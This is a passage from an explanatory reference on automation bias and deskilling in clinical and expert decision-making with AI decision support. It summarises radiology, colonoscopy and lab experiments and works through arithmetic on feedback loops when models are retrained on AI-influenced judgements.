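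An experimenter could distinguish anchoring from the rational use of evidence by showing the expert a number that she knows to be random. Her judgement would still move towards the number if she were anchoring, but not if she were treating it rationally as evidence. The experimenter could also vary whether she sees the recommendation before or after her own reading of the case. Evidence should count equally in either order, while an anchor works mainly when it comes first.

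This complicates measuring w, because the formula needs an initial judgement, and asking for one gives the expert an anchor of her own. She may then move less towards the recommendation than she would in a clinic where it is on the screen from the start. Of the 156 participants in Green and Chen's study who described how they had used the score, about half started from it and adjusted, and 37% made their own judgement first. The two groups were equally accurate, but the comparison is only suggestive because participants chose their own method.

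Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how 227 professional radiologists updated their judgements. The radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients, with or without a model's output and with or without the patient's clinical history. The model, CheXpert, was trained on more than 224,000 X-rays with labels extracted from radiologists' written reports, so it counts as expert-trained. Some participants read the same patients' X-rays under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings to limit the effect of memory. The researchers assessed the readings against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists who worked without the model.

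On its own, the model agreed with those specialists more closely than 78% of the participants did. Seeing its output reduced the average gap between the participants' probabilities and the model's by 18%, but it didn't bring the participants closer to the specialists on average. The clinical history, which the model hadn't used, did bring them closer to the specialists, but only by 4%.

Gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the average. The model's output helped when the predicted probability of the condition was close to 0%. It did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range, and when the radiologist would otherwise have been confident that the condition was absent. These harms are incompatible with ideal updating, because more evidence can't make someone who uses it correctly worse off on average.

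To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, the researchers fitted an equation to their reports:

log-odds after = b × (evidence from the output) + d × (log-odds before)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A radiologist who updated ideally would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count as evidence from the output only what it added to their own information. In the best-fitting model, b (the weight on the output) was 0.26 and d (the weight on the radiologist's own reading) was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the output much too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the output as independent of their reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

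Suppose one patient in five has a condition, a radiologist's own estimate for this patient is 20%, and the model's output is 50%. With the estimated weights, she raises her estimate to about 30%, treating an output well above the usual rate as evidence of the condition. But she has already seen much of what the model responded to, and a middling output from a model with access to the same film may be a reason to lower her estimate. When the output was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas correct use of the information would have lowered them.

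The radiologists therefore gave the model's output too little weight overall and still counted some of the evidence twice. Distrust doesn't seem to explain this, since only 16% said they thought the model was inaccurate. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference. Anchoring could explain part of the shift in their judgements, because those who received the output saw it alongside the X-ray, and the study did not include a meaningless number for comparison.

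### Looking less carefully

An expert may also stop examining the case once the system's output seems to answer the question. This can lead to both forms of automation bias: following a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) and missing a problem the system didn't flag (an error of omission).

The radiologist's errors alone don't prove that she looked less, because she could have examined every image and then trusted the model anyway. To find out, researchers would need to record how long she spent, which images she opened or where her eyes went. They could also use scans with a second abnormality that the model had missed. If she kept searching, she should find it as often as she did without the model. Agarwal and colleagues found that the model's output made radiologists about 4% slower, so their participants don't seem to have been using it as a shortcut.

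*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment on wrong advice in radiology, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up without using a model. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and twelve of the remaining forty were wrong.

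| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is large even for the very experienced radiologists. But they saw a suggestion in both sets of readings, so the first column includes the help that correct suggestions gave. The difference between the columns is therefore larger than the harm that wrong suggestions would do compared with no suggestion. The system's first suggestions were also all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Their trust was therefore partly a rational response to a misleading sample.

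*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a study in which nine readers each examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel wall), with and without AI findings. Some of the AI findings were false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false alarms as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

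That last result is evidence that experts can resist bad advice, but it rests on only 30 pairs of readings. It also concerns false alarms, which a reader can check by looking at the spot the system marked. When the system misses an aneurysm, the reader has no marked spot to check.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports a similar effect of experience. In the research it describes, physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when an AI gave them wrong advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students given the same task deferred to the wrong advice more often than experienced doctors did. Experience alone doesn't easily explain both these findings and the mammography results, so the task probably matters as well. A doctor can check an argument about a diagnosis against what she knows, but a bare BI-RADS category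 includes no reasoning to check.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave a reason each time they revised a reading of a mammogram. When they changed the rating, their reasons were fairly evenly divided: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than their first judgement, or the reason was something else or unclear. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. The AI had evidently made some residents look again rather than search less, while others became more certain without having noticed anything new in the image. The residents' accounts give some idea of the mechanism, but people don't always know why they changed their minds.

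Studies of automation bias often can't show why an expert agreed with a recommendation. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast-imaging residents, the researchers recorded automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. These matches are easy to count, but they include residents who would have made the same mistake without the AI. The measure also doesn't distinguish residents who didn't look at the image from those who examined it carefully and were persuaded.

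### When disagreeing is costly

A doctor can follow a recommendation without believing it. If she overrules the model and is wrong, the record will show that she ignored a warning, and a patient's lawyer could use that against her.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, work out the consequences in a mathematical model, without experimental participants. Consider a doctor deciding whether to order a test. An unnecessary test has a cost of c₁, and missing the disease has a cost of c₂. If she cares only about the patient, she should order the test when the probability of disease is above

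c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂)

With costs of 1 and 9, the threshold is 10%. Now suppose the model recommends testing, and that missing the disease after ignoring this recommendation would cost her an additional Δ in blame, audits or regret. Her threshold falls to

c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

If Δ is 10, the threshold is 5%. A doctor who still thinks the risk is 7% after taking the model's recommendation into account will now order the test, even though she believes the patient would be better off without it.

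McLaughlin and Spiess show that when a doctor fears blame for going against a recommendation, her decisions get worse on average because she stops acting on information that only she has. In some circumstances, they are worse than if she had received no recommendation. The effect is greatest when the right answer is uncertain, because a doctor who is sure she is right expects no blame.

The paper also derives the additional penalty from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the recommendation sets the doctor's idea of the normal choice, a bad result hurts more after she departs from it than after she follows it. This would affect her even if she faced no legal consequences and nobody ever reviewed her decisions.

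Asking for a probability and a decision separately would help to distinguish this mechanism from anchoring and updating. If an expert follows the recommendation only to avoid the consequences of deviating from it, her decision will change but her probability won't. Removing the threat of an audit should then weaken the effect, except for any part due to loss aversion. Agarwal and colleagues asked for both answers, and the radiologists' probabilities changed too, so fear of blame can't be the whole explanation there. The radiologists also lowered their estimates on average when the model was confident that a condition was absent. This doesn't fit another possibility the researchers considered, that liability might make radiologists willing to raise their estimates after seeing the output but not to lower them. But the patients were past cases over whom nobody could be sued, so the experiment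 provides little evidence of how strong fear of blame is in a hospital.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child-protection hotline workers who used a model trained on later foster-care placements. A technical fault had caused the system to display wrong risk scores for some families. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had no list of the faulty scores, but they had heard what the caller said, which the model had not used, and they could compare the score with the family's history. So professionals can catch a model's errors in ordinary work, at least when they have other information to judge it by and need only talk to a supervisor to override it.

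### When the output is a share of one's colleagues

A doctor who sees BAIT's percentages of colleagues may follow the majority because she thinks her colleagues have noticed something she missed, which is a form of updating. She may also follow it because she doesn't want to be the odd one out, which psychologists call normative conformity.

To test for conformity, an experimenter would keep the number the same and change its description. One group of doctors would read that a model's estimate of the probability that surgery is right is 80%, and another that 80% of their colleagues would operate. The groups could still differ because doctors believe their colleagues know more than a computer, so the experimenter would also vary whether colleagues will see the doctor's answer. The wish to fit in should matter more when they will, while the evidence is equally good either way.

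The neonatal and life-support studies did not make these comparisons, so the size of the effect for BAIT is unknown. There is some reason to expect an effect, because the decisions depend partly on values. Yaniv and colleagues (2011) found that in matters of taste, similarity to the adviser best predicts whether people take advice. Choosing between surgery and comfort care is much more serious than choosing music, but it also has no agreed correct answer. Specialists at the same hospital are about as similar to the doctor as advisers can be.

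Overlapping evidence is a problem here too. If 36 colleagues trained together and discuss cases every week, a percentage based on their judgements may contain far less independent information than the 36 opinions it appears to represent. The doctor may even have been one of the 36, in which case a small part of the advice is her own earlier judgement.

### When the evidence contradicts the advice

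All of this would matter less if experts noticed when a model was wrong and stopped following it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors do so when they can see the evidence. They recruited doctors online for two experiments, with final samples of 105 and 118. Each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. Labels attributed to an AI described half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The researchers had made up the labels, which were unrelated to how patients responded. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

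In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. After the last patient, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer for both groups was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled low sensitivity |
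|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The doctors still believed the labels after evidence from 60 patients had contradicted them. Only the doctors in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5. Their ratings didn't predict how often they gave the treatment.

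The doctors' own choices made the evidence misleading, which may help explain why they missed the AI's mistake. In the first experiment, they treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, and treatment worked. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. A doctor who compared only these overall recovery rates would have seen apparent support for the AI. To discover the mistake, she had to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients. But she would have left only about three of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive untreated, so she had very little evidence for the second comparison.

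That explanation doesn't work for the second experiment, where both groups recovered at the same rate whether or not the doctors treated them. Vinas and colleagues suggest that the doctors experienced an illusion of causality, in which people who often see recovery follow a treatment tend to credit the treatment and overlook how many patients recover without it. The doctors treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so they would have seen about 16 treated patients recover in that group and about 8 in the other. Consistent with this, doctors who treated more patients in a group tended to rate the drug as more effective for that group.

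The researchers accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong reasons not to, and these doctors knew nothing else about the disease. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. But this defence applies better to the decision to treat than to the later ratings of how well the drug had worked, which should have taken the recoveries into account. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier study by the same group, so medical training provided no obvious protection.

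The call workers had information about each family that was independent of the score. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study had only the label and the results of their own decisions, which the label had already influenced. Doctors in practice usually know much more about their patients, but hospital outcomes are slower and less clear than a message saying that the patient has recovered. Doctors also don't usually find out what would have happened, if treated, to the patients they chose not to treat.

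Experts can correct a model through a feedback loop only if their disagreement appears in the data. If developers trained a model on the treatment choices from the first experiment, it would learn to recommend the drug more often for patients labelled highly sensitive. The choices would look like the independent judgements of 105 doctors, and developers could not tell from them that the label was meaningless.

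## Does the change last when the model is switched off?

Using a model for long enough may change how experts judge even without it. Carry-over, written c, measures how far their unassisted judgements have moved towards the model:

c = (later unassisted judgement − earlier unassisted judgement) ÷ (model's output − earlier unassisted judgement)

Suppose a model's bone-age estimates are, on average, ten months higher than a radiologist's. After using it for a year, she reads a new set of X-rays without it, and her estimates are three months higher than they would have been before. Her c is 3/10, or 0.3. The formula resembles the one for the weight on advice, but a radiologist can give advice a high weight just by copying the model's number, without learning anything. A positive c means she has learned something that carries over to X-rays for which she hasn't seen the model's output.

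An expert may also get worse at any part of her work that the model does for her, because she gets less practice at it.

The two effects would look different in a radiologist's unassisted judgements. If she has adopted the model's standard, her judgements will shift towards the model's, even in cases the model gets wrong, and will change little where the two already agreed. If she has lost skill, she will read less consistently or overlook things, whatever the model's output would have been. This loss may make her agree with an accurate model less than before, so c could be zero or negative even though using the model has changed her a great deal.

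In the lens model, an expert who adopts the decision-support model's standard changes the weights she gives the cues, so G (how well her weights match the cues' actual relation to the outcome) can rise or fall. Lack of practice lowers Rₛ (how consistently she applies her weights) or C (how well she notices what the usual cues leave out), and a drop in either makes her judgements less accurate.

Establishing either effect requires a comparison with similar experts who never used the model, because judgement also changes with practice, new guidelines and different patients.

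### The nurse who could predict the model

Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner, leads a clinic for children with hydronephrosis at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto. In hydronephrosis, urine builds up in a kidney and makes it swell. Sometimes the cause is an obstruction that needs surgery. Rickard reads kidney ultrasounds almost daily to judge which children might have such an obstruction. If she needs to know more, she can send a child for a nuclear scan, which is more invasive.

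SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes the hospital's silent trial of a model that classifies ultrasounds. In a silent trial, researchers run a model on new patients without letting its output inform their care. Rickard oversaw the model and, over time, found she could anticipate its classifications. Over three years, the share of children with hydronephrosis she sent for nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%.

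Kwong and colleagues published the case in 2024 as *When the Model Trains You*. They attribute the change to Rickard's exposure to the model and call it induced belief revision, which they divide into two kinds. Data-induced belief revision comes from collecting and labelling the data. Someone who reviews hundreds of old ultrasounds and records each child's eventual diagnosis is in effect practising how to read them, even if nobody ever builds the model. Model-induced belief revision comes from repeatedly seeing a model's inputs and outputs, until the clinician can anticipate its prediction for a new image.

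Only the second kind is carry-over from a model. To tell the two kinds apart, researchers would need to know whether Rickard's referrals began to fall before she saw any of the model's output.

The paper's full title, given by Medical Xpress (2024), describes the model's task as predicting obstructive hydronephrosis, so the model was not trained simply to copy nurses' or radiologists' readings. *Longitudinal image-based prediction of surgical intervention in infants with hydronephrosis* (Khondker, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which Rickard and the model's creator, Lauren Erdman, co-wrote, covers a related task. Its models separate infants at high risk of needing surgery from those at low risk. For someone reading an early ultrasound, surgery is an outcome, but it is also a surgeon's decision. If the silent-trial model had similar labels, what Rickard learned from it may have partly reflected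 surgeons' decisions as well as the condition of the kidneys.

The case involves one clinician and no comparison group. The hospital maintains that nothing else about her practice changed, but it's hard to rule out the effect of experience. Three years of daily practice could improve anyone's reading of ultrasounds, and the results of the scans she ordered would have shown her when she had been too cautious. Fewer scans are also an improvement only if the children who weren't scanned had no obstruction that needed treatment, and the hospital's account gives no figure for that. It's also impossible to calculate c without knowing how many children the model would have sent for scans.

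Even so, the case suggests a problem with how hospitals test models. A silent trial is supposed to show how a model performs while care goes on as before. If the clinician who oversees the trial is learning from the model, care changes during the trial, and a later comparison with "usual care" will understate the model's effect. Rickard's team suggests limiting how much a model can influence the clinicians who will use it, especially where one person provides most of the care.

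The hospital has since planned a clinical trial. According to the registration reproduced by Syfrah, one clinician will make a plan and may revise it after seeing the model's prediction. A second clinician, who doesn't know whether the first changed the plan, will make the final decision. This design keeps a recommendation from directly deciding a child's treatment, but it wouldn't remove any influence the model had already had on the second clinician.

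### Errors that outlast the adviser

Experiments can supply the comparison group that the SickKids case lacks. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments, all with lay people and an invented disease. Participants looked at pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. Half learned that a sample with more dark cells is positive and one with more light cells is negative, and the other half learned the reverse. All had to pass a practice round before continuing.

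Some participants then saw a label, "positive" or "negative", above each sample, supposedly from an AI. The researchers had written the labels, so no model was trained. In the first two experiments, the labels were right for 50 of the 60 samples. The other ten, in which 40% of the cells were dark, were all wrongly labelled positive. These samples were harder than most but not ambiguous, and people without the labels rarely got them wrong.

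The first experiment tested only whether people would follow the labels. Psychology students who saw the labels misjudged an average of about two of the ten critical samples, compared with fewer than one for students who didn't see them.

The other two experiments took the labels away. In the second experiment, participants then classified 25 more samples on their own. In the third, one group classified 40 samples with the labels and then 40 without, while another group did the reverse. On-screen messages made clear when the AI was off.

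*Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) repeated the second experiment's design with 86 medical students, half of whom saw the labels. The task needed no medical knowledge, so the students weren't experts at it, but the researchers thought medical students might take a diagnostic task more seriously than the general public would. The results were similar. The table shows how often participants got the critical samples wrong.

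| Experiment | Participants | With the labels | Afterwards, without them | Comparison group, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (2023) | 199 adults online | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| Third (2023) | 197 adults online | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| Follow-up (2025) | 86 medical students | 35% | 26% | 1% |

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. Participants may have learned the AI's wrong rule, or they may have stopped looking carefully while the labels were there and been slow to start again.

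The other samples favour the first explanation. Samples with 60% dark cells were the mirror image of the critical ones and should have been about as hard. After the labels disappeared, the people who had seen them got only 1–2% of these wrong. If they had simply been careless, they should have made mistakes on both kinds.

The researchers also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer and which the AI had never labelled. In the third experiment, participants who had already used the AI's labels classified 74% of these samples in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 53% for participants who hadn't used them yet. Among the medical students, the figures were 76% and 39%. Participants seem to have moved the boundary between positive and negative, as they would if they had adopted the AI's criterion.

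Noticing the AI's mistakes wasn't enough to prevent this. In the third experiment, about four in five participants reported noticing errors in its recommendations. Practising without the labels first didn't help much either. Participants who did so got 7% of the critical samples wrong before the labels appeared and 37% afterwards.

It may have been reasonable for participants to learn from the AI. They received no feedback on their answers, and the labels matched their own judgement on all the easy samples, so they might have concluded that they were misperceiving the close ones. But they had also been told the correct rule and had shown that they could apply it.

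Accurate advice can also have a lasting effect. On all the other samples that had a correct answer, the medical students who had seen the labels had an error rate close to 0% afterwards, compared with 2% in the comparison group. With so few errors in the comparison group, the gain could not have been much bigger. Go players had much more room to improve, and their decisions became more accurate after the program AlphaGo appeared.

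### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Doctors with a higher adenoma detection rate (the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma) prevent more cancers. An AI detector marks suspicious spots on the live video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. All were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. The centres introduced an AI detector at the end of 2021 as part of a larger trial that randomly assigned it to be on or off by date. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without it, from roughly three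 months before its introduction and three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the detector arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

Before the detector arrived, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when it was off, they found them in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

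The researchers suggest that endoscopists who get used to support become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when a detector was on. A doctor who waits for the system to mark a growth might keep that habit when the system is off. But the Polish study has no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking, so it can't show whether they had become less able to recognise adenomas or were searching less thoroughly.

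A change in the patients may also explain the fall in the detection rate. The trial randomised the days on which the detector was on, but not which patients were examined before and after its introduction. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists who needed a colonoscopy for other reasons. The number of eligible colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the detector. If the additional patients were less likely to have adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, the detection rate would have fallen whatever the doctors did.

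The results from days when the detector was on make this explanation hard to dismiss. The endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, compared with 28.4% before they had the detector. The difference was not statistically significant, but randomised trials have found that detectors raise the rate by about eight percentage points on average, so one would expect an increase. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the detector couldn't make up for it, or the patients had changed.

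Data from centres without the detector over the same months would have helped to settle this. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the finding an early signal and suggests seasonal variation as another possible cause.

If the Polish decline is real, it also affects how to interpret those randomised trials. They compare colonoscopies with and without a detector, often by the same doctors in the same period. Such a comparison in Poland would show a gain from 22.4% to 25.3%. The gain would be real for a patient who came on a day when the detector was on, but it would be weak evidence that patients were better off than before the centre bought the system.

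*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had a detector, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Six had already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The study measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the type of growth.

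| | Before | With the detector | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The detector helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish endoscopists were still using the detector on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that lost skill might return once endoscopists stop using the detector. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from the detector while it was on. If they paid little attention to it, we have no reason to expect that they came to depend on it.

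The studies also used different measures. The Norwegian study didn't count polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be the ones a less attentive doctor misses first. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas (the larger or more abnormal ones) found per colonoscopy hardly changed. Both groups of doctors may have kept finding the larger growths and missed only small ones, although advanced adenomas were rare enough that a modest decline could have gone unnoticed.

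The Norwegian result is also weaker evidence of no effect than it first appears. The confidence interval for the experienced endoscopists includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. For the inexperienced, an average of 17 months separated the first phase from the last. Trainees would normally improve over that time, so a stable rate could mean that some learning was lost. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. This study had no group that never used a detector either.

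Neither paper describes the labels used to train its detector, although such systems usually learn from images in which people have marked the polyps. This omission matters less here than it did for the tissue samples. A doctor can adopt a model's standard only if it differs from her own, but any system that reliably does part of her work could weaken her skills by giving her less practice.

### Never acquiring it

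A trainee who relies on a model may never develop the skill she would need without it. Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, a study at Frankfurt's Goethe University with 291 lay people recruited online. Participants used the opinions of four fictitious experts to judge whether an imaginary market was in a high or low state. A hidden rule determined each expert's reliability, and participants learned the market's true state after every decision. They made 60 decisions in twelve blocks of five.

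About half the participants also saw a model's predictions during the first six blocks. The researchers had trained the model on data generated by the hidden rule, and it was right about 85% of the time. They removed the predictions without warning after the sixth block.

Participants who used the model chose correctly 71.7% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who worked alone. After the model was removed, its former users chose correctly 61.9% of the time, while the others had improved to 65.1%. The users had increasingly followed the model's predictions but had not got better at recognising when it was wrong.

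The model's users had still learned something. In the first block after the model was removed, they were right 61.3% of the time. The comparison group, which worked alone, had improved from 55.6% at the start of the experiment to 66.1% by that block. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, both groups probably started at a similar level. The model's users therefore seem to have learned roughly half as much as the others, though figures from single blocks are noisy.

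About 12% of the model's users saw it make a mistake on their first decision, and they overruled it more often from then on. After the model was removed, they were right 65.4% of the time, about the same as people who had never had it, while the other users were right 61.4% of the time. The difference between the two groups of users falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But chance decided who saw an early mistake, so the difference is some evidence that relying on the model kept people from learning.

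People who had used the model did worse without it than the comparison group, as expected from lack of practice. If they had instead copied the model's criterion, they should have done better than the comparison group, because the model was usually right.

Trainees don't always lose out in this way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists who trained with a detector later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study looked back at the records of only six endoscopists. The results may differ because a polyp detector marks a spot the trainee can examine herself, while the Frankfurt model gave an answer with no way to see where it came from.

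### How much carries over, and for how long?

Of the experiments here, only the tissue ones can be used to estimate c. The AI was wrong about every critical sample, so the gap between its error rate and an unassisted person's is 100% minus the comparison group's error rate. In the second experiment, c is (18 − 5) ÷ (100 − 5), or about 0.14. It is 0.28 in the third experiment and 0.25 in the follow-up with medical students.

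The same calculation for the phase with labels gives between 0.31 and 0.34. So between two fifths and nine tenths of the AI's influence on these samples remained after the AI was removed, a wide range for experiments that used the same pictures and the same wrong rule.

The averages probably don't describe a typical person. In the third experiment, the standard deviation of participants' error rates after the labels disappeared was 38 percentage points, more than the average. Some people seem to have adopted most of the AI's rule while many others ignored it. In a hospital, the same average c could mean that every doctor has moved a little towards the AI's rule or that a few have moved nearly all the way. The second case would be easier to miss in the department's overall figures.

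How long carry-over lasts is even less certain. The tissue experiments tested people within minutes in the same session. Rickard's referrals changed over three years, but she was still being exposed to the model. In Norway, colonoscopies done after the detector was removed took place on average about four months later than those done with it for experienced endoscopists, and six months later for inexperienced ones. Those intervals are more realistic, but the study measured how much the endoscopists found, not whether their judgement had moved towards the detector's.

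None of these estimates of c comes from practising experts using a model trained on experts' judgements. Habits built up over decades might make experts harder to influence than people who learned a rule five minutes earlier. Experts might also use a model every working day for years.

Feedback may make a large difference. In Frankfurt, where participants learned the right answer after every decision, the users' disadvantage shrank from about five percentage points in the first two blocks without the model to about one in the last. In the tissue experiments, participants never learned whether they were right, and much of the AI's error persisted. The tasks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that feedback was the reason. But if it was, carry-over should last longest where experts rarely learn the right answer, as in bone age assessment or decisions about life support.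 Developers also have the most reason to train models on experts' judgements in those areas.

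## What happens when the model is retrained on judgements it influenced?

When developers retrain a model on assisted judgements, the weight on advice (w) determines how much the old model influences the new labels. Carry-over (c) determines how far the judgement of the experts who supply those labels has shifted. The example below uses simple arithmetic to show how the two interact. It is this reference's own illustration, not a published model, and it leaves out most of what makes real cases differ.

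Suppose the experts in a department all judge a certain kind of case alike. Their unassisted judgement is e and the model's output is m. In each round, the experts decide new cases with the output in front of them, and developers fit the next model to those decisions. Meanwhile, the experts' own judgement moves slightly towards the model they have been using:

new m = (1 − w)e + wm

new e = (1 − c)e + cm

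Suppose e starts at 50 and m at 60, with w at 0.6 and c at 0.1. These values are close to the few measurements from lay people, but the measurements of c covered a single session, whereas a round of retraining could last a year.

| Round | Experts alone (e) | Model (m) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 1 | 51 | 56 | 5 |
| 2 | 51.5 | 54 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 51.75 | 53 | 1.25 |
| Limit | 52 | 52 | 0 |

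The gap halves each time because the new gap is always (w − c) times the old one. The quantity cm + (1 − w)e is the same after every round as before it, so the starting values m₀ and e₀ determine where the two meet:

[c·m₀ + (1 − w)·e₀] ÷ (c + 1 − w)

In this example, that is (6 + 20) ÷ 0.5, or 52. The first model contributes a fifth of the final judgement, even though developers have replaced it many times. Without carry-over, the first model would contribute nothing and later models would return to the experts' 50. If the experts gave the output a weight of 0.9, the first model would contribute half, and the model and the experts would meet at 55. If they always adopted the output, the model would never change and the experts would eventually reach 60.

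The table is the same whether the truth is 50 or 60. If it is 50, the experts started out right and ended up 2 points too high, which is drift. If it is 60, they ended up 2 points closer to the truth, which is improvement.

Whether retraining helps depends on the true value. If developers had left the model at 60, carry-over would eventually have brought the experts to 60 too. If the true value is 50, retraining therefore limited the error, because the experts' judgement pulled the model back towards 50. But if the true value is 60, retraining made a perfectly accurate model less accurate. The assisted judgements, which determine what happens to patients, also got worse, falling from 56 in the first round to 52.

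### A small error in every round

So far, each new model has reproduced its labels exactly. Suppose instead that its scores are always 1 point too high. This could happen if the model is too simple for the task and misjudges one kind of patient in the same direction every time.

Without carry-over, the experts stay at 50 and the model settles at 52.5. Each round adds an error of 1, while the experts correct 0.4 of the error that had already built up. The error stops growing at 2.5, because 0.4 of 2.5 is 1, which matches the error added each round.

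With carry-over at 0.1, the gap settles at 2, but the experts and the model both keep rising by a tenth of the gap, or 0.2, in every round. After 50 rounds both are about 10 points higher. A hospital that monitored how well its doctors and its model agreed would see a constant gap, smaller than the one in the harmless case.

Upward errors in some rounds and downward errors in others would average out if the experts' judgements didn't change. With carry-over, a fifth of each error permanently shifts the point where the experts and the model converge, so both wander over time and nothing returns them to where they started.

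A constant push can also come from the people the model judges. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, consider a college that uses a model to select students. Applicants find out what last year's model rewarded and change their applications to match. The college retrains the model every year, but because human labels are expensive, the previous model labels most of the new examples. Xie and Zhang prove that the acceptance rate then rises every year, while the share of applicants who are truly qualified can fall after the first year. If human labels are scarce enough, the model ends up accepting everyone. In simulations on several datasets, the acceptance rate rose towards 100% with one human label for every twenty from the model. No expert uses the model in this set-up, so w and c play no part and the whole effect comes through the data.

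### Climbing and sliding

The experts in the illustration give the model the same weight whether it is right or wrong. Real people might recognise a bad recommendation and ignore it, or they might make a good one worse. The framework of Sühr and colleagues allows for any pattern of reactions.

The collaborative characteristic function is a curve that plots the quality of a model on the horizontal axis against the quality of the decisions people make with it on the vertical axis. Both are measures of closeness to the truth, which the organisation can't see. Along the 45-degree line, people using the model do exactly as well as the model alone.

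Suppose the first model scores 70 and doctors who use it score 78. If developers train the next model on those doctors' decisions and it copies them perfectly, it also scores 78, and the doctors start from there. On a graph of the doctors' scores against the model's, the curve lies above the diagonal where doctors improve on the model, so the next model scores higher. Where the curve lies below the diagonal, doctors make the recommendations worse, and the next model scores lower. The point where the curve meets the diagonal is stable because the next model scores the same as the last.

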